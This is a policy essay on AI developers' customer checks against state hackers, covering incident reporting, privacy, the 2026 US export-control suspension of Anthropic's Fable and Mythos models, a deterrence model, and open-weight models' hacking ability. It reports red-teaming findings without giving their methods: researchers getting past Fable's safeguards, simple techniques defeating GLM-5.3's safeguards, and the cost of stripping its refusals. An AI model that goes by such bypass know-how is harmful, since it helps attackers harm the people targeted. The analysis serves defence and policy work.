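A public report can reach people a government might never think to warn. A small hospital can check its network against a published list of hackers' servers without knowing anyone at the developer or in government. But hackers also read these reports and learn how they were detected. The developer also decides which cases to publish, and when. In a test by an outside laboratory, Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Fischer and Presta.

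Developers can report sooner and more frankly when reports are confidential, because they don't have to protect their reputation or detection methods. Moran's bill tries to encourage such reporting by preventing anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments also couldn't use the information to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting rule itself. Agencies could still use it to respond to a threat, and anyone who learned the same facts another way could still sue. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as they are in California and New York. In the EU, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

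These protections are generous to developers. If a developer reported that it had ignored warnings about a hacker for six months, regulators could not act on the report. Supporters can reply that without such protection, the developer would have written a vaguer report or investigated less carefully.

US law protects a bank from lawsuits by a customer it reports. Moran's bill would keep a developer's report out of evidence, but it doesn't expressly protect a developer from being sued if it wrongly names an honest customer. It also doesn't ban the developer from tipping off the suspect. Congress would need to add both provisions if it wanted the law to work for reports about customers as well as models.

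A reporting rule would also need to set how much suspicion triggers a report. If developers had to report every alert, the developer in the earlier example would report about 10,000 honest users to the government along with 90 state-linked accounts. Developers would have the same incentive as banks to over-report. If they had to report only after an analyst had linked an account to an actual intrusion, they would file far fewer reports, and most would be worth reading.

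None of the deadlines is short enough for a report to help stop an attack that takes three hours. Reports that arrive after a few days can still help agencies warn other targets and connect cases, particularly if developers are allowed to send a partial report first. Moran's bill allows this and requires updates as the developer learns more.

The Commerce Department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours for the most urgent cases and 30 days for the rest. Details of a live investigation could therefore circulate fairly widely. The bill does not provide for telling other AI developers, although the same hackers may have accounts with several of them.

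### Sharing between rival developers

Developers can warn each other directly. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Antitrust law limits what competitors may do together, but passing on a hacker's server address is fairly safe. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

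An agreement to refuse a particular customer is riskier. If the four largest developers jointly cut off a start-up that competes with them, the start-up could accuse them of a boycott, and the accusation might be correct. It is safer for developers to share the evidence and decide separately whether to refuse the customer.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an explicit antitrust exemption and protection from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of an attack. It also required them to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. The law therefore suits sharing server addresses better than sharing customers' names, although a name from an identity check may be the most useful thing one developer could tell another. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, which made it a poor basis for a permanent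 arrangement.

### The privacy of monitored users

Investigating an alert often means a stranger reads someone's conversations. In the example with 10 million accounts, about 10,000 honest people would have their conversations read. Some of them would have discussed their health or their clients' secrets on the same account. Developers can reduce the intrusion by showing analysts only the flagged messages at first and by recording who opened what.

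Investigators need old messages to reconstruct an operation, but hackers could steal stored messages and courts could demand them. In 2025, OpenAI generally kept API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, while Anthropic could keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years. By the end of a three-month campaign, a 30-day log would have lost most of the messages. Keeping flagged messages longer is a reasonable compromise, but it loses early requests that seemed harmless, and hackers deliberately disguise their requests.

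The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily giving the contents to the government, though it is debatable whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot. The act makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and for protecting the company's own rights or property. Espionage seldom creates such an emergency, so a developer that wanted to hand over a suspected spy's messages would probably have to rely on the property exception or wait for a warrant.

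Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which gives users little idea of when it does so. A developer could often report the hackers' servers and the victims' names but withhold the conversations until a court ordered their release. It would also need a policy for dealing with foreign governments, because some would describe dissidents as hackers.

Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, pay for an arrangement in which the developer deletes each request as soon as the model has answered it. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but analysts can't read earlier requests or compare them with activity on other accounts. If the Lisbon firm had such an arrangement, the developer might know only that its classifier had fired several hundred times in one night.

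The developer could ask these customers to keep their own logs and hand them over after a serious alert. An honest hospital would probably agree, but a hacker would delete or forge the logs. The developer could instead keep a limited record of times, network addresses and classifier scores, but not the messages themselves. That would often be enough to link accounts or spot a stolen key, though it would not show whether the ministry had agreed to a test. For the strongest cyber abilities, the developer can refuse to serve customers whose requests it can't review, which is Anthropic's default in its trusted access program. Some security firms would then have to choose between using those abilities and keeping their promises of secrecy to clients.

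## What happened when the US government barred foreign nationals from two models

From 12 to 30 June 2026, Anthropic needed a US government licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5. The same requirement applied to Claude Mythos 5 for most of that period. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the licence requirement the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

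### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

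The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The White House reportedly planned a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days to satisfy industry, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The article also notes that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model can stay with those partners. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days for access to a model.

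### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic also required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around those safeguards.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled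 both models for all customers and left its other models running.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials later said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. They had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

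### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the same tool that had stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says nobody had used these grounds before to cover every foreign person in every country.

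The letter applied even to Anthropic's own staff because of the deemed-export rule. It barred an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, from the two models unless he was a permanent resident.

The legal theory is fairly strong for employees who handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology, but weaker for customers who type a question and read the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that these customers never see the weights or the source code, so Anthropic has not released the technology to them. The Bureau's own view for years had been that using software remotely was not an export.

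Commerce could reply that sharing a chatbot's answers is a deemed export because customers can use them to extract the model's abilities through distillation. But the essay notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

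Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### Two accounts of the danger

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. All three accounts can be true if Lutnick repeated the regulation's description of the risk without giving evidence for it.

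In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for these assessments. But officials reportedly told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

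Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. The researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. A Chinese intelligence service therefore did not need Fable for this particular result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

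Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its models back, but other researchers could repeat its tests, so the tests are good evidence that Amazon's result was minor. They are much weaker evidence about the danger of diversion in general. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable has the same abilities behind its safeguards. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a technique that unlocks a wide range of those abilities.

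The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a small failure justified withdrawing the model because a larger one might follow. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this standard would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. That seems right if a narrow bypass alone is enough to justify withdrawal. The government's case would have been stronger if it had shown that this bypass could lead to something worse.

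A nationality rule was also a strange response to a bypass, which works just as well for an American criminal.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

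| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public, with strong safeguards | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first. This order makes sense as a customer check, because the government could name the organisations that would use Mythos but knew almost nothing about Fable's users. The list of organisations also replaced the nationality test with one Anthropic could apply, since it only had to know which organisation held an account.

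Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments. As DW reports, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

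In its announcement, Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the testers. When it finds a significant safeguard bypass or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and notify the appropriate officials. It will also share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

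These promises come closer to a duty to investigate customers than the state laws on AI incidents do. A Russian group's theft of a ministry's emails would probably count as malicious activity, even though it would fall far below California's threshold of $1 billion in damage. But the published terms don't define malicious activity or set a deadline. Anthropic might satisfy them by reporting every suspicious account to the government or only confirmed break-ins. The promises also don't bind OpenAI or Google, whose models the same hackers may use.

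Breaking the commitments could bring a severe penalty, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to keep them or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep officials satisfied, even on matters the commitments do not clearly cover.

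### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

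OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned. About 20 companies got access, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had permitted OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

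OpenAI waited even though no export-control letter forced it to. Refusing would have been a considerable risk, because the government had just taken a competitor's model off the market.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Officials went over it the next day with representatives of more than a dozen companies, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The officials said the tests would cover only closed models for now, which excludes open-weight models.

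The executive order classifies the cyber test and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast the framework to everyone. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Nvidia, which supports open models, took part in the August meetings.

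The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and then sued, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. By mid-September the government had given Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

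### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now has what amounts to a licensing regime. Officials set the standards, decide who gets early access and approve the date of public release. On this view, the letter to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every developer that followed.

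Some groups on the right agree. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler also defended Commerce's process, telling Congress that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

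But Kessler weakened the claim that participation is voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools" at its disposal to limit their models if they did not follow the order's process.

The critics seem right about the few American companies with the most capable closed models. Those companies must expect that releasing a model against the government's wishes could lead to an export-control letter. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights face much less pressure, at least for now. An ordinary licensing law would give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, but companies that negotiate with the White House have no public guarantee of any of these.

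Many of the critics accept that the government should have some power to stop a release. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should have this power, provided that it rests on a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

### Why verification has to come before the rule

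To obey the June letter without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to know whether each user was a US citizen, a permanent resident or neither. An IP address might have shown that a user was in Texas, but not whether the user was an American or a French student.

Anthropic's current identity checks would not have been enough either. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID, but most American driving licences don't show citizenship, and a Brazilian passport doesn't show that its holder is a permanent resident of the United States. Many users also reach a model through their employer's software, so Anthropic would have needed those employers to check their own staff. Greenberg Traurig notes that the restriction could extend to internal tools and automated agents that send requests on a foreign employee's behalf.

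Anthropic also had no time to check its users' nationalities. It said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and checking even 100 million of them in 90 minutes would have meant checking about 18,500 people a second. Anthropic already knew which organisations were in the small group of Mythos partners, but they lost access too because it had no system for separating their foreign employees from the rest.

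A government that wants to restrict a model by nationality should therefore decide what counts as proof, let business customers certify their employees' nationality, and test the verification system before the rule takes effect. It could also prepare a list of organisations that would keep access in an emergency. The annex of 26 June provided such a list, but two weeks after the shutdown. If officials had agreed on the list beforehand, American companies that protect power grids could have kept using Mythos while the government and Anthropic argued about Fable.

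The classifier that Anthropic built to block the reported technique applies to every Fable user, so the company did not have to check users' nationality to use it.

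## Judging whether the checks deter state hackers

If the June ban on foreign users had lasted, an intelligence service that wanted Fable could have lied about its nationality or switched to another company's model. State hackers have much the same choice when a developer checks its customers. Whether the checks protect anyone depends on how good the other company's model is and what the hackers risk by using the model with checks.

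### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Joseph Nye explains in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence means making people believe an act will do them more harm than good. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt likely to fail or to take too much time and money. Deterrence by punishment relies on later penalties, such as sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation.

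Most customer checks work by denial. Identity and ownership checks make an account harder to get, and monitoring makes the developer more likely to cut off an operation before it succeeds. A developer can do all this without knowing who the hacker is, whereas punishment usually depends on naming the right culprit, which can take years. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase until US prosecutors identified a criminal gang in 2015.

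Investigations can deter attackers through both denial and punishment. If a developer warns the victim in time, the operation fails, which is denial. If it gives a government enough evidence to charge or sanction someone, the investigation leads to punishment. Nye also describes a way to punish attackers without identifying them, which is to publish their code so that software makers can fix the flaw. This can make an expensive zero-day exploit worthless. A developer that discloses the servers and malware used in an operation punishes the attacker in a similar but smaller way.

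States usually fear exposure less than criminals do. A criminal whom the police identify may go to prison and lose the money, whereas an intelligence officer works for a government that denies the operation, refuses extradition and keeps paying the officer's salary. Most serious intrusions are espionage, as Nye notes, and since most large countries spy on each other, one more accusation rarely does much harm. Accusing a state can also harm the accuser. When the US blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the claim. Their doubts faded only after a leak exposed an intelligence source by suggesting that the US had access to North Korean networks.

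Nye argued in *Can China be Deterred in Cyber Space?* (2016) that it may be easier to deter China from acts of force than to deter non-state groups from lesser acts. China would hurt its own economy if it blacked out the American power grid, a restraint Nye calls entanglement. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world, so it has less to lose. But stealing a ministry's emails does little damage to the thief's economy, so entanglement protects least against espionage, which is mostly what developers have found state hackers doing.

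### What charges and sanctions have changed

The most encouraging case is China in the mid-2010s. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in September 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years.

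The decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to American pressure, public exposure and a reorganisation of the Chinese military then under way. Some hackers may simply have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Russia and North Korea changed less. The US charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 and again in 2020, when the charges included attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The unit whose officers were charged in 2020 tried to black out part of Ukraine in April 2022. The US Treasury sanctioned North Korea's main hacking groups in 2019, and in February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. North Korea needs the money partly because of other sanctions, so more sanctions were unlikely to stop it.

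These histories are weak evidence either way, because governments tend to charge the most active groups, which might have become still more active without the charges. Nye warns that it is always hard to tell whether deterrence caused a particular outcome, because that requires working out what would have happened without it.

Charges can still affect individuals. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom US prosecutors accuse of hacking for Chinese intelligence, when he arrived in Milan. A contractor who hopes to travel or work abroad has more reason to worry about arrest than an officer who never leaves the country. If a developer's identity checks helped investigators name contractors, the checks might increase the risk for some of them, even if their government did not care.

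### A simple model of the hacker's choice

Suppose a hacker is choosing between a commercial model with customer checks and an alternative without them, such as an open-weight model. The choice depends on five quantities:

- V is what the operation is worth if the hacker completes it with the screened model.
- p is the chance that the developer stops it.
- C is the cost of getting past the checks, such as buying identities or setting up a front company.
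- L is the loss if the developer stops the operation and exposes the hacker.
- F is what the operation is worth with the best unscreened alternative, after its own costs.

The hacker uses the screened model only if

(1 − p)V − C − pL > F.

With V = 100, p = 0.2, C = 10 and L = 25, the left side is 80 − 10 − 5 = 65. If F is 70, the hacker goes elsewhere. The developer sees one fewer attacker, but the operation is still worth 70, so the checks have removed only 30% of its value. If F is 50, the hacker stays and accepts the risk.

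The numbers are invented, but they can show which changes matter most.

| Case | Value with the screened model | F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hacker, good alternative | 65 | 70 | Alternative |
| State hacker, weaker alternative | 65 | 50 | Screened model |
| The same, but the developer stops 40% of operations | 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 | 50 | Alternative |
| Criminal who risks prison (L = 200), weaker alternative | 80 − 10 − 40 = 30 | 50 | Alternative |

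Doubling the developer's chance of stopping the state hacker reduces the value of the screened model by 25, while doubling the loss from exposure reduces it by only 5. Better monitoring is therefore much more effective than harsher punishment in this example, partly because punishment only takes effect when the developer catches someone.

None of the hackers in the table gives up hacking. A hacker would quit only if both options were worth less than whatever else they could do with the time. Customer checks can reduce the value of the screened model, but they do not change F.

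The formula also assumes that a hacker who is caught gets nothing from the operation. Often the hacker could continue with an open-weight model the next day. If F is 70 and the hacker can still get all of it after losing the account, trying the screened model first is worth 65 + 0.2 × 70 = 79. That is more than the 70 from starting with the alternative, so the hacker would try the screened model first, even in cases where the simple formula predicts the opposite. To deter the hacker, the developer would have to do more than close the account. It would have to reduce the value of the rest of the operation to less than 25, for example by warning the target quickly.

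Hackers also have to guess p, the chance of being caught. Nye stresses that deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and that different parts of a government may judge the same risk differently. A developer that catches 40% of operations but never discloses them may deter fewer people than one that catches 20% and publishes every case. But publishing can also lower p if the next group learns from it how to avoid being caught.

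### How good the unscreened alternative is

Open-weight models have improved quickly at hacking. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated its cyber abilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also matched it to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but in another comparison it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tests.

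GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai tested it with vetted security partners during that time. The company then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, so its vetting of users lasted two weeks.

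GLM-5.3 still struggles with long operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a serious fault in a tool for secret operations.

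Shorter tasks are cheap enough for a government to pay for many of them. Software projects such as Firefox often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits only required the victim to visit a web page.

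GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but anyone can download the model and repeat the tests on it.

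A state also doesn't need much hardware to run a model like GLM-5.3. The model has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up about 320 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. The November rule on rented chips applies only above roughly 760 chips.

Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. CAISI put the gap at about four months. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the British government estimated in spring 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind and that the abilities of the best models were doubling every four months. If that pace continues, a model six months behind has a little over a third of the leader's ability.

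F is not necessarily a third of V, because the ratio depends on the target. If a ministry runs an email server with a flaw that has been public for a year, either model can probably break in, and the operation is worth the same with both. If the target is well defended, the older model may fail entirely. F is therefore likely to be close to V for phishing and poorly maintained networks, and much lower for targets that need a new exploit or a long, undetected intrusion.

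Whether the checks deter a hacker also depends on which closed model the hacker can get. Few hackers could get an unrestricted Mythos as an alternative to GLM-5.3. An ordinary account is easier to get, but the developer blocks much of the most useful help. For some attacks GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool, and then the hacker has no reason to apply for access to a closed model.

Hackers' choices suggest that F was fairly low until recently. The Russian and Chinese groups that Anthropic caught between December 2025 and August 2026 could have used open-weight models, but they accepted the risk of using Claude. Some may have used both. Most of that period came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, though, so the same groups might choose differently now.

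### What Moonshot removed

A developer of open-weight models can't check its users, but it can try to make the model less useful to hackers. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web, still far above the previous model's 33%.

The removal left F slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, but F was still much higher with the new model than with the old one. General programming skill probably accounts for most of the score, and Moonshot could hardly remove that from a model it sells to programmers. A state could also train the missing material back in, using its own exploits as examples.

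China may restrict open-weight releases. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent, but the draft export catalogue that followed in October exempts published weights. Stricter rules would mainly lower F for hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only for future models. China's own hackers could still use the country's closed models.

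### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. It is mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, and its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year.

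The committees have trouble tracking even law-abiding users of these models. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any of those developers, and a hacker who uses the models leaves no more of a record than the two companies did.

The report estimates that someone could spend $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October. Public reports said the attacker used an open-source testing tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. No customer check at an American developer would have stopped that attacker. The case shows that such tools work against real companies, but it doesn't show that a state was responsible.

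The committees write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber security. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag seems to contradict this. The committees rely on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3. An index that combines many tests can show a longer lag than one hard test. In either case, a check that keeps hackers away from the best closed model delays them by months rather than years.

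Several of the report's 12 recommendations would help American companies know which models they are running, including a standard for recording where a model came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists others, such as banning Chinese models from federal contract work. A foreign intelligence service would ignore all of these. The committees also want an American open-weight initiative, which could reduce dependence on China but might give hackers another good model that needs no account. The government could limit this risk by testing each model's hacking ability before publication.

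### Bills to punish those who copy American models

Congress is considering a more direct punishment for foreign companies that distil American models. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a House bill introduced in April, would have the government identify those responsible for "model extraction attacks" within 180 days and publish their names. The committee that runs the Entity List would vote on whether to add them, along with any affiliate in which they own at least 50%. The President could also freeze their American assets. IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0.

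Senator Bill Hagerty's office announced a similar Senate bill on 5 August, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act. It has sponsors from both parties and would authorise export controls and Treasury sanctions against the companies responsible.

The House bill's main definition covers extraction, which means taking a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". It does not cover using a model to hack someone. A Russian officer who used Claude to break into a ministry would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the officer used a false identity.

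The bill also deals with "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly help barred users reach a closed model despite its location restrictions. The definition applies regardless of what the users want the model for, so a Chinese firm that sold Claude accounts to intelligence officers could have its assets frozen. But the vote on the Entity List would cover such a firm only if it had helped with extraction, and the public list would name only those who conducted or directed extraction.

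Location creates another gap. The government would identify providers that are based in China, Russia or another designated country, or controlled by a company there. An independent reseller in Vietnam that supplied accounts to hackers but had nothing to do with extraction would probably not be identified. Congress could close these gaps by covering any foreign business that knowingly supplies accounts for hacking.

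The US can already charge hackers with computer crimes under other laws, and since 2015 a presidential order has allowed sanctions for serious cyber attacks. Extending the bills to account sellers would therefore add more than extending them to hackers, which would add little.

AI companies may fear sanctions more than intelligence services do, because the companies want chips, investors and foreign customers. But being on the Entity List did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. Listing the company again would change nothing, though frozen assets or lost customers might.

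If the bills deterred extraction, they could still hinder state hackers indirectly by slowing the improvement of open-weight models, which would keep F lower. IAPS thinks distillation has probably helped Chinese developers keep up. Nobody has measured how much it helped, and Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and a large supply of smuggled and rented chips.

### Telling deterrence from diversion, delay and detection

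Suppose Anthropic bans 40 state-linked accounts one year and 20 the next. The drop might mean some hackers have given up, moved to another model such as GLM-5.3, or become better at hiding. Developers mostly publish counts of banned accounts, and those counts don't show which explanation is right.

Deterrence would mean that states attempt fewer operations in total. The evidence would have to come from victims, through the firms that investigate break-ins, because only they see attacks regardless of which model the hackers used. Even a fall in attacks could have other causes, such as better patching or a diplomatic agreement. A fairer test would compare groups that relied heavily on screened models with groups that did not, before and after a developer tightened its checks. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 and Anthropic's in October might have allowed such a comparison, but GLM-5.3's weights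 came out at about the same time.

If the checks **divert** hackers to open-weight models, developers will see less misuse, but victims will see as many break-ins as before. Chip controls similarly led some buyers to go through other countries. Investigators could confirm diversion by looking for open-weight models on servers they seize, or for traces of such models in the attackers' tools. The South Korean bank attacks are an early sign that such evidence exists. Diversion still helps if open-weight models are less effective for hacking, which investigators could measure by comparing how often attacks succeed with each kind of model.

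**Delay** is easier to observe. Researchers can record when a closed model first gains an ability, when an open-weight model matches it and when hackers start using it. They can also track how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. A delay helps only if defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were widely available. The number that users had patched when GLM-5.3 came out would better measure how much the delay helped.

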